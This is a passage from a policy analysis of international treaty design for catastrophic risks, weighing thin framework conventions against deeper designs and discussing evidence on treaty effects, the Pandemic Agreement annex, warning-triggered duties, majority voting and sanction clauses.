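This falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 3.8 per cent, so the historical record by itself gives little reason to reject any lower figure. A yearly risk of 3.8 per cent would mean a 62 per cent chance of nuclear war within 25 years, while a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent would mean about a 0.25 per cent chance. Governments could honestly report either yearly figure, and reviewers could not prove them wrong.

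Requiring governments to work through scenarios would be more useful. Each government could describe what would happen to its people if, say, world harvests fell by a third for three years, then explain what it would do and who would be in charge. Reviewers can test the answer by asking where the food would come from. If governments also give probabilities, they should give a range and their reasons, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a measurement. An international scientific panel could supply common scenarios, which would make the reports easier to compare.

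Some findings from these assessments would be dangerous to publish. A thorough assessment of biological risks might identify the pathogens an attacker would most want to engineer and the gaps in a country's defences against them. Wilson noted in 2013 that people could already order custom genomes online for a few thousand dollars, so a large part of what an attacker lacks may be knowledge of what to make. A report covering many hazards would add to the danger by bringing together information about weaknesses in laboratories, power grids and food supplies that is now scattered across many documents.

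The usual solution is to publish a summary, share more with other parties and withhold the most sensitive details. The British government, for example, keeps its full risk assessment classified and publishes a shorter register based on it. But campaigners and journalists cannot use classified information to build public pressure, which Creamer and Simmons think is one of the main ways reporting works. Governments can also cite security to withhold information that is merely embarrassing. Paragraph 5 limits this a little, since a state has to say what kind of information it is withholding, and reviewers can ask why another state with a similar laboratory published the same details.

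## Whether a thin treaty would be too weak

Governments might join a thin treaty in large numbers, file their reports and be no safer for it. The case for expecting this has four parts:

1. States accept only duties that they would have met anyway, or nearly so.
2. The more states a treaty includes, the less it can require, because the least willing ones hold down the terms.
3. Nothing obliges the parties to add strict protocols later, so the treaty may stay as weak as it began.
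4. Meanwhile, governments can point to the treaty as proof that they have acted, and stronger measures lose support.

If all four claims are true, a thin treaty is worse than none. If only the first three are, it mostly wastes diplomats' time.

### Why good compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s some lawyers and political scientists had noticed that states obey most treaties, even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. They concluded that violations usually come from vague wording, too little staff and money, or changed circumstances, and that help and openness work better than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that the sample was biased, because states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

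They compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a treaty requires a 20 per cent cut in some pollutant from states that would have cut it by 18 per cent anyway. Every state complies, and the treaty achieves an extra cut of 2 percentage points. Another treaty requires the same cut from states of equal size that would have done nothing. Half of them comply and the rest still do nothing, so the average cut is 10 per cent, and the second treaty achieves five times as much as the first despite its lower compliance.

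Deeper treaties also need stronger penalties. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them together. Each would gain most by keeping its own tariffs high while the other cut, so only the fear of retaliation makes them comply. In the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern should appear wherever a state can gain by cheating while others comply.

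The history of arms control partly supports the claim that states promise only what they would do anyway. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Their 1979 agreement would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments could keep to such limits without changing their plans much. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapon, and the first START treaty cut warheads by about 40 per cent. Neither relied on formal penalties. Downs and colleagues accept that these treaties look like exceptions, although they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains the cuts better than the treaties do. The claim therefore describes a strong tendency, with exceptions at moments of political upheaval.

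A thin treaty fits this theory awkwardly, because even a procedural duty can have some depth. If a government has never worked out how its people would eat after three failed harvests, a duty to do so changes its behaviour. Yet a government that skips the exercise gains little over its neighbours, unlike one that cheats on tariffs. It is more likely to fail through neglect, so reminders and technical help are a sensible response. However, Downs and colleagues also describe depth as the share of the possible benefits of cooperation that a treaty captures. By that measure, a treaty of assessments and reports is shallow, because it leaves warheads and dangerous laboratories as they were.

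### What studies of treaty effects have found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties work. Writing for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which his team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

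Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. They also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results.

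This counts against a thin treaty, which would rely mainly on oversight and transparency. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". They warn that such treaties may do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review and was linked to more child labour, while the main post-war trade agreement was linked to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

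The review is less damning than its title. "No measurable effect" covers treaties that failed and treaties that researchers have not studied well enough, as Poirier and Hoffman themselves point out. The method also hides the size of the effects. To compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

*Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate*

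An improvement of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 2, and so does an improvement of 10 points with a standard error of 5. The averages therefore show how reliably researchers detected an effect, not how much good the treaty did.

Selection is a problem here too. Governments may turn to treaties for their hardest problems, which would make treaties look less useful than they are. They may also accept penalties mainly where they already want cooperation to succeed, which would exaggerate the benefit of enforcement. But states may also join treaties when they are already improving, which would make the treaties look better. Because the bias can run in either direction, defenders of weak treaties cannot use it to dismiss the whole result. Creamer and Simmons did find some benefit from repeated reviews under the torture convention, though that finding was fragile.

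Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which gives defenders of a thin treaty some support. In an interview with Nautilus magazine, one of the researchers suggested that the negotiations, with the press and campaign groups watching, may matter more than the law that follows. Talks on a thin treaty could attract the same attention. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already begun to change course. A burst of attention at signing would also do little about eruptions and pandemics, which will still be dangerous a century later.

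### Membership against depth

Poirier and Hoffman also report signs that treaties have weaker effects when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because a consensus among many governments has to accommodate the most reluctant. Downs and colleagues noted in 1996 that many deep agreements have few members and that large ones tend to be shallow, but they left open whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership.

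Suppose, purely for illustration, there are 100 countries. Sixty would accept at most 1 unit of extra effort against some danger, thirty would accept up to 4, and ten would accept up to 10. Each treaty requires the same effort from all its parties, and countries that stay out do nothing extra.

| Effort required from each party | Parties | Total extra effort | Lowest extra effort in any country |
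|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The middle treaty is the best of the three for a total-effort problem such as emissions. For a weakest-link problem, such as a pathogen that could escape from any laboratory, only the shallow treaty helps, because at least sixty countries would change nothing under the other two.

It also matters which countries join. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is very demanding, but none of its parties has nuclear weapons. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, generally favours starting with a small group of states that accept demanding commitments, but he accepts that a security agreement may achieve almost nothing if it leaves out a few difficult states. The objection to wide membership is therefore weakest for nuclear war, where a treaty without the nuclear powers would leave the danger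 almost unchanged.

However, powerful states may leave even a treaty that demands little of them. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention and dozens of international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect no earlier than a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027.

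The convention had never set a binding limit on American emissions, so leaving it lifted few obligations. Leaving also carried little penalty, since the remaining parties cannot restrict trade with a country merely because it has left. The same order did not include the Montreal Protocol, which does have trade restrictions against non-parties. This contrast suggests that a treaty with few obligations and no penalties may be easy to leave, though it does not prove that penalties keep states in, because the ozone rules are also much cheaper to follow.

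Membership of the climate convention had let the United States rejoin the Paris Agreement quickly. The country left the agreement in November 2020 and was back within a month of a new president giving notice in January 2021. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would first have to bring the country back into the convention. Lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

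### Whether thin treaties grow stronger

Supporters of framework conventions can accept a shallow first treaty because they expect it to deepen. Downs uses the term "transformationalists" for those who hold this view most strongly. They recommend nearly universal membership, soft initial duties, decisions by near unanimity, and negotiation instead of penalties. Like Bodansky, they expect governments to change their minds as they talk and learn together.

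George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom published a critique of this model in 2000, subtitled "Triumph of Hope or Experience?". Downs had described an early test of the model in his 1998 article, using figures from a 1997 conference paper. The test covered fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Fourteen had started with all the features that transformationalists recommend. Seven had started with a smaller group and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more members over time.

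The median enforced agreement was 53 per cent deeper than the median soft one, and the difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The enforced agreements also grew in membership by an average of 308 per cent, enough to take a group of ten states to about 41. Across all fifty agreements, deeper ones tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

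This is the most direct evidence on whether thin treaties deepen, but it is far from conclusive. The researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement began, so they credited the treaty with changes that would have happened anyway. Downs himself calls the scale crude. With only seven enforced agreements, one or two could account for most of the growth in membership. States may also have accepted enforcement on problems where they expected large gains, in which case the problem mattered as much as the treaty's design. More than two-thirds of the soft agreements had achieved something, a better record than the objection implies.

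Downs thinks that governments change their preferences mainly when technology or prices change. A commission of European states banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies had developed water-based ones. Reconnaissance satellites helped arms control because each side could count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. Talks change preferences much less reliably, as decades of negotiations over Cyprus show. Downs adds that campaigners and the media bring new information to governments whether or not they have joined a treaty. If he is right, the parties to a treaty on catastrophic risk would strengthen it mainly when protection became cheaper. They could help by paying for research, but meetings alone would do little.

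Both sides of this debate cite the ozone treaties. Downs and colleagues called the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing economists who argued that it required only cuts that polluters were already willing to make. They said most of the reductions to date had come before ratification. This may be a fair description of the original 1987 text. But companies may have looked for substitutes partly because they expected controls, so the negotiations could have caused some of the early cuts. The parties also later replaced the first limits with complete phase-outs. The case is good evidence that a shallow treaty can deepen, but the Protocol had binding limits from the start.

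Protocols to a framework convention can take many years to adopt and bring into force. States adopted WHO's tobacco convention in 2003 but did not adopt its first protocol, on illicit trade, until 2012, and that protocol entered into force only in 2018. Parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste adopted a protocol on liability in 1999, and 25 years later it still lacked the 20 ratifications it needed. Villalobos and Maas, who favour a framework convention on AI, warn that it could prove ineffective "like many framework conventions before it" unless it contains some strong duties.

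The tobacco convention has nevertheless had effects beyond its protocols. Uruguay relied on it to defend its tobacco controls before an international tribunal. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* says the convention was of paramount importance in that defence, and argues that negotiating and ratifying a treaty gives its standards legitimacy. A government that halted a dangerous line of research might need similar support if a foreign company sued it. However, the tobacco convention sets out measures that governments should take, and a treaty that only required them to assess the research would be less useful in court.

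The American withdrawal counts against the more optimistic theories of learning. The United States had taken part in the climate convention for more than thirty years, with access to all the shared science and meetings, before its government rejected the convention entirely. Diplomats and scientists may well have learned a great deal from one another, but norms that depend on a country's officials can disappear when the country elects a different government.

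### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement is a current test of what happens when states postpone the hardest part of a treaty, in this case the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of using them. Countries where an outbreak begins would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return they want assured access to the products companies develop from them.

Deferring the bargain has not made it easy. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries wanted users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously. It is hard to make a company supply vaccines in return for a sequence if nobody knows the company used it, so developing countries would be handing over data with no guarantee of receiving anything. In July 2026, negotiators were also still working on the contracts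 with users, the laboratory network and the definition of a benefit.

States had hoped to finish negotiating by the World Health Assembly of May 2026. Instead they agreed to continue for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, which carries WHO's announcement. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to leave out influenza viruses, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy organisation Third World Network. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported the opposite view from one of the agreement's architects that same month. WHO reported more progress at the ninth round of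 talks in November, but the round did not produce a final text.

Even if the Assembly approves the annex in May 2027, the agreement will need 60 ratifications before it binds anyone. It would take effect at least two years after its adoption and more than seven years after the start of COVID-19.

A framework convention would have avoided this delay, because states could have signed the general text in 2025 and negotiated the annex as a protocol. But developing countries have a good reason to hold out. Richer countries want their cooperation on samples most, and if they promised it in a first treaty, they would have less to bargain with when the talks turned to vaccines. Separating the two parts would give states a treaty sooner, but with no assurance that the second part would follow, and the weaker side would lose the protection that linking them provides. A convention on many hazards would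 face this choice repeatedly, since the countries that gain from a protocol will often be different from those that bear its burdens.

### A forum that is ready after a disaster

A thin treaty might still be worth having because states could use it after a shock. Phelan and Pillai observe that many of the major outbreaks since 2000 led to new international rules or bodies, though most were narrow. The main exception was the broad revision of the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. Attention fades between crises, so Phelan and Pillai wanted a framework convention that states could adopt quickly after COVID-19, with a regular conference to keep the work going.

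The response to the Chernobyl accident is probably the best example of a ready forum. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On 26 September, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which entered into force in October. The agency already had nuclear experts, a secretariat and a conference where governments could meet, so states did not have to create them first.

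COVID-19 is a less encouraging case. WHO also had experts, a secretariat, an annual assembly and the power to adopt treaties, and the Pandemic Agreement still took more than three years to negotiate, not counting its annex. Sharing vaccines during a pandemic asks more of a government than telling its neighbours about a nuclear accident, because some of its own citizens may have to wait, and a standing conference does not settle which countries should bear that burden.

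The worst hazards might leave no survivors to hold a conference. For those hazards, the forum would be useful only if states acted on a warning, such as an engineered virus that escaped but failed to spread or an asteroid that passed very close to Earth, and governments have often forgotten near misses more easily than disasters.

### Whether a weak treaty displaces stronger action

The claim that a weak treaty takes the place of a better one has the least evidence. Poirier and Hoffman reasonably note that negotiations use up money and attention that might do more good elsewhere. Downs and colleagues cite a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which governments could agree on because it placed no meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution kept increasing. This shows that the plan failed, but it displaced something better only if the same governments would otherwise have agreed to real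 restrictions, which they had just refused to do.

Landmines are a counterexample. States already had an agreement with fairly mild rules on mines when more than a hundred of them decided to ban the weapons outright in 1997. Downs points out that they went ahead without China, India, Pakistan and Russia because they thought they would lose too much by waiting for those countries. The existing agreement did not prevent the ban, and its failings may have helped campaigners explain why a ban was necessary. The European Union likewise adopted binding rules for AI companies while helping to negotiate the Council of Europe's much softer convention.

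Displacement seems more likely in small countries, where the same few officials would have to do both jobs. It could also happen if governments came to treat the new conference as the only proper place to discuss a hazard. A state that opposed limits on its weapons or its AI companies could then insist that every proposal go through that conference, and could block any proposal there if the conference worked by consensus.

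## Designs meant to make the treaty stronger

Several authors have suggested ways to strengthen a broad treaty. Villalobos and Maas would include some firm duties from the start. Rhodes and Kemp suggest duties that increase when warning signs appear. Wilson would let a majority of the parties make decisions that bind the rest, and Kohler would let parties put pressure on a government that refuses to act. Each design would also drive some states away.

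### Firm duties where states already agree

Villalobos and Maas want to keep the wide scope of a framework convention without the usual wait for protocols. The Cartagena and Nagoya protocols, for example, entered into force 10 and 21 years after the biodiversity convention did. The international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, expects long delays. Governments choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and they usually still are when they turn to the protocols.

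Their answer is a hybrid like the Basel Convention, with detailed rules on the issues that states have settled and protocols for the rest. For AI, Villalobos and Maas suggest that the convention include:

- bans on a few kinds of highly advanced system, such as those that can make long-range plans, may pursue the wrong goals or would be easy to misuse
- an institution that can check compliance at once, or at least a basic system that the conference of the parties can expand without a protocol
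- a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates
- economic rewards, such as access to other parties' markets for those that meet the treaty's safety standards.

Some supporters of a single convention fear that states will otherwise end up with two rival AI treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on the safety of models, while China led a group of developing countries that cared more about sharing the benefits. One convention could contain general duties on both safety and benefit-sharing. It would also bring everyone into the talks early, which can make states more likely to join. India has never signed the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, and Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it.

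It is hard to find issues on which the danger is serious and states really agree. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as evidence of agreement, but a government can vote for such a resolution without accepting a ban on anything its own companies are building. For example, a ban on long-range planning might well cover some of the systems AI companies already sell that carry out long tasks on their own.

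The same problem would be worse in a treaty on all hazards. States could probably accept firm duties on asteroid warnings and volcano alert levels, but would leave nuclear arsenals and advanced AI to protocols. The treaty would be strictest where governments were most willing to cooperate anyway, as Downs and colleagues would predict. It would still do more about neglected hazards such as volcanoes than a thin treaty would.

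A list of compulsory protocols would stop governments from objecting that a subject lay outside the treaty. But governments can negotiate as required and still not agree. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex have already missed one target date.

The economic rewards are probably the most useful part of the design, because they make staying out costly. They work only if some states with large markets join, and they could conflict with World Trade Organization rules. States might therefore have to agree on exceptions to those rules, a possibility Wilson also raised for his own treaty.

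A hybrid need not deter many states from joining. If an important state will not accept a proposed duty, the negotiators can move it to a protocol. But each such move makes the convention more like the thin treaty they wanted to improve on.

### Duties that grow when warning signs appear

Rhodes and Kemp offered the tail risk treaty only as an idea to explore, mainly for environmental dangers, and did not work out an example. They found that the gap it would fill in climate law also exists in the law on ecosystems.

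One possible subject is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. If it collapsed, northern Europe would cool sharply and tropical rains would shift, with serious damage to harvests. Instruments moored across the Atlantic have measured the flow since 2004, and it averages about 17 million cubic metres a second. A treaty might contain these terms, which are purely illustrative:

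1. The warning sign is the average flow over the past five years, as measured by instruments that the treaty names.
2. The threshold is 13 million cubic metres a second.
3. Once the average falls below the threshold, each party must pay an agreed sum into a food reserve within six months and cut its emissions faster than it had pledged, by a rate fixed in the treaty.
4. These duties apply unless two-thirds of the parties vote to stop them.

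The last term follows the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which treated its final cut in CFCs the same way. Governments would agree in advance on who must do what, so they would not have to bargain over it during an emergency.

In 2009 and 2010 the flow fell by about 30 per cent for roughly a year, then recovered. A treaty that used a one-year average would have reacted to this false alarm. The five-year average would have avoided this, but it would also be slow to show a real collapse. If the flow suddenly fell from 17 to 8 and stayed there, the average would be 15.2 after one year, 13.4 after two and 11.6 after three, so the duties would begin only in the third year.

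Nobody knows whether 13 is the right number, either. Titton (2026) points out in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* that it is difficult to assign probabilities to many tipping points.

This uncertainty can destroy cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) showed this with an experiment on 500 students in Germany. The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the contributor. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players announced non-binding pledges.

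The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, and ten groups played each version. The versions differed only in what the players knew about the exact threshold.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
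| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second version, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the third version, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss.

The sharp drop follows from the players' incentives. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*. Buying it therefore makes sense for a selfish player only if:

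*15 ÷ W ≥ 0.95, so W ≤ 15.8*

The extra chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer when the range is 10 chips wide but only €0.75 when it is 20 wide. At the wider range, each player does better by leaving the expense to others.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did no such damage. For a tail risk treaty, learning where a tipping point lies may therefore be more useful than learning exactly how bad it would be to cross it. But countries may need to know the location very precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 550 parts per million, a wide range.

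A treaty can set an exact legal threshold for when its duties begin, but governments still won't know how close the real tipping point is. They will therefore still be tempted to ignore those duties and leave the effort to others. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when uncertainty is large, states need penalties such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A tail risk treaty would probably need them too.

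A real warning would arrive after years of uncertainty, when governments might already have fallen behind. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this situation with 40 groups of six people in Australia, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each person started with $40 and could pay up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

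Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them got a warning that narrowed the range. The table shows how many groups had paid in at least $120 (the average threshold) by the end.

| Information | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold known from the start | 9 of 10 |
| No warning | 3 of 10 |
| Warning that it was between $84 and $156 | 4 of 10 |
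| Warning that it was between $108 and $132 | 7 of 10 |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with so few groups, the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning reached $132, the total that guaranteed safety, at $22 a person. Most gambled on contributing less. A treaty could set the response at the safe end of the range in advance, which would remove the option to gamble if governments complied. Students playing for small sums are only a rough guide to whether governments would.

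Some warnings come too late for prevention. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), coral reefs have already passed their tipping point and may functionally collapse within a decade. Emission cuts begun only after that discovery could do little for them. The automatic response should therefore include measures that help even after the tipping point, such as the food reserve in the example. Some hazards may come without any usable warning, such as an engineered virus released by an attacker who tries to hide the signs.

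A government that faces steep cuts when a warning sign appears has a strong reason to question the instruments that detected it, and governments that fund those instruments could stop doing so. Naming the data source in the treaty and making the response the default both help, but choosing a response that demands little of governments helps more. The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, led only to shared information and more observations, so no government had much reason to object.

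A tail risk treaty should be fairly easy to join, because its most expensive duties may never apply. Governments would withdraw later, as the sign approached the threshold that triggers these duties, to avoid the cost. The treaty could require five years' notice of withdrawal, or hold departing states to any duties that began during the notice period. Either rule would make some governments more reluctant to join.

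### Decisions that bind the minority

Wilson wanted his body of experts to run the treaty from day to day. The experts could propose changes to the treaty, such as adding a new technology, and a change would bind every party once a simple or two-thirds majority of all the parties approved it. The same kind of majority could override a decision by the experts.

A country that led the world in a newly discovered dangerous activity could refuse new rules made by ordinary amendment, but the vote Wilson proposes would bind it to them.

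Wilson did not choose between a simple majority and a two-thirds majority, but the choice would make a large difference. In a treaty with 150 parties, a simple majority is 76 votes and two-thirds is 100. If overriding the experts took 100 votes, they could ban a technology against the wishes of 99 governments. A two-thirds requirement protects a minority of governments from amendments but makes it harder for them to overturn the experts' decisions. It would make more sense to require two-thirds to change the treaty and a simple majority to overrule the experts.

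Majority voting is compatible with the principle that states must consent to their obligations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty being amended provides otherwise. By joining, a state would agree in advance that others could outvote it. Wilson's model was the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which already works this way.

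Unlike that procedure, Wilson's vote could extend the treaty to a technology invented after a state joined. That state's parliament would be approving rules it could not foresee, and some constitutions might not allow that.

Votes would also be distributed very differently from the burdens of compliance. A hundred governments without an AI industry could ban a technology that a handful of countries were developing. They would have a fair claim to a say, since an AI catastrophe would harm them too. But a country that lost the vote could still leave the treaty, so the majority could impose only rules that the minority preferred to withdrawal.

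The Montreal Protocol originally guarded against this by giving extra weight to countries that consumed large amounts of ozone-depleting substances, but Wilson's proposal has no equivalent. A similar rule for AI, based on computing power, would probably give the United States a veto.

Letting majority votes bind every party would probably deter more of the powerful states from joining than any other design that does not involve coercion. Negotiators could let each party reject a decision within six months, as parties to the ozone convention can with annexes, but the state that a decision was aimed at would be the first to reject it. A more promising compromise is to use majority votes only for procedural matters, such as which hazards governments must assess, and to require each state's consent to limits on its conduct. Few states would stay out over that, but the main weakness of a thin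 treaty would remain.

### Pressure on governments that refuse to act

In The Regulatory Review, Kohler proposed two clauses to deal with governments that fail to act against an urgent existential risk. The first, in his new agreement, would let parties take "all necessary lawful forms of action" to compel another party to act. States would add the second, which he calls an existential risk sanction clause, to other agreements, on any subject, whenever they amended them. It would let a state suspend its obligations under the amended agreement to a government that failed to act.

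The sanction clause is meant to make up for the limits of the first device. A new agreement cannot override older ones unless all their parties consent, so a state that wanted to punish a reluctant government could still be bound by its existing promises to that government. Kohler would amend the older agreements one at a time.

Treaties bind only their parties, so Kohler's agreement would give no right to compel a state that had not joined, and a government that expected to become a target could stay out. The sanction clause could still apply to such a state if it had accepted the clause in a trade deal.

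**Suspension.** Under the Vienna Convention, a state can suspend a treaty in response to a breach only if the breach is "material", meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has many parties, all of them except the offender must generally agree to suspend it, but a state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

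These rules concern the treaty that the offender broke. If a state wanted to suspend a trade agreement because another government had broken a separate treaty on pathogens, it would normally have to rely on the law of countermeasures, which allows an otherwise illegal act in response to another state's wrong. The state must first ask the offender to comply, and its response must be proportionate and end once the offender complies. Lawyers disagree about whether states that were not directly injured by the breach can take countermeasures.

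The sanction clause avoids most of these difficulties, because the Vienna Convention allows states to suspend a treaty on terms set out in the treaty itself. The European Union provides a precedent, having put human rights clauses into many of its trade and cooperation agreements since the 1990s. It has used them mainly to cut aid after coups and has rarely restricted trade, which suggests that governments hesitate to use such a clause when it would hurt their own businesses.

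The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it prevails over any conflicting treaty. An accidental laboratory leak is not an armed attack, so Kohler's agreement could not by itself entitle the parties to send troops to seize the laboratory. Because the agreement allows only "lawful" measures, the parties would have little beyond diplomatic and economic pressure.

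Consent given in advance might not help much. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi. Burundi rejected the force, and the Union's leaders dropped the plan the following month.

Economic pressure would work better against some countries than others. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of goods a year under a trade agreement, and suspending the agreement would add a 10 per cent tariff to those goods. The tariff could cost up to $1 billion a year, so a government that could make its laboratories safe for $50 million would have good reason to comply. It might still refuse if it considered the laboratories' work vital to its defence. A country with a large economy could also retaliate, and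 the countries with the biggest nuclear arsenals and the most advanced AI mostly have large economies.

Tariffs also take months to have an effect, while a new virus can spread around the world in weeks. This is a problem for Kohler, who had mainly biological risks in mind. The sanction clause would work better against a government that neglects laboratory safety for years.

It is also unclear who would decide that a government has failed to act. Kohler wants the clause to work before his main agreement takes effect, but that agreement contains his only procedure for identifying urgent risks. Until then, each state would presumably judge for itself, and a state in an unrelated trade dispute could use the clause as a pretext. The clause would need its own independent panel to make that judgment.

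The right to compel would probably reduce the main agreement's membership more than any other design here. Weak states would expect to be its targets, and powerful ones would not want to accept the principle. The sanction clause would shift some of the loss of members to other treaties. If some parties to an important agreement refused the clause, Kohler proposes that the rest rescind the agreement and make a new one without them. If 20 of the 100 parties to an aviation safety agreement refused, for example, the other 80 would no longer share safety rules with those 20, and could use the sanction clause only against one another.

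Kohler's alternative is for one major power to press for the clause in its own agreements as they come up for amendment. This need not break up any existing treaty, but it could take many years, and other governments might see the clause as a tool of that country's foreign policy.

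## The UN disaster convention and other routes to negotiation

No government has taken up any of the proposed conventions. The nearest thing to a cross-hazard convention now under negotiation is the UN convention on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. It is mainly about relief after events such as floods and earthquakes, but its draft also covers disasters that people cause, and would oblige every party to reduce the risk of both natural and human-caused disasters.

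### From draft articles to a conference

The text began with the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft rules for the UN General Assembly to consider. According to the UN's history of the talks, the Commission took up the subject in 2007 and finished in 2016, when it adopted 18 draft articles and recommended that states turn them into a convention. The Assembly then asked for comments, held debates and set up a working group. On 4 December 2024 it decided to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2027, 20 years after the Commission started work. On 15 December 2025 it called a conference for 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary.

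So far governments have mostly collected amendments rather than negotiated over them. The Platform on Disaster Displacement (2026), a state-led initiative, counted 45 submissions by June 2026. A working group of the Assembly's legal committee met six times in April to discuss those that had arrived. Its chair reported that many delegations had simply restated proposals they had already submitted or were about to submit (UN Transcripts, 2026). The group agreed to compile all the amendments into one text and gave states until 15 May to add more. Russia asked for and received confirmation that the officers of the next meeting would deal only with procedure.

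That next meeting, of a preparatory committee, took place in New York from 31 August to 4 September. Its job, as the UN's *Sixth Committee (Legal)* sets out, was also narrow: to pass the compiled text to the conference, decide which outside organisations could attend, and recommend rules of procedure. The United States, Cameroon and Palau (for a group of small island states) submitted further proposals after the committee met, so the text is still open to change.

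The Philippines had offered to host the conference in Manila, but the UN has since announced that it will not take place there and that a new location is under consideration. The January dates have not changed. Delegates will have 15 working days to work through 18 articles and 48 submissions, and they are supposed to seek consensus.

### What the draft would cover

The International Law Commission's 2016 draft defines a disaster as "a calamitous event or series of events" that causes widespread deaths, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage, "thereby seriously disrupting the functioning of society". The preamble mentions both natural and human-made disasters. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it covers both a bad flood and an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

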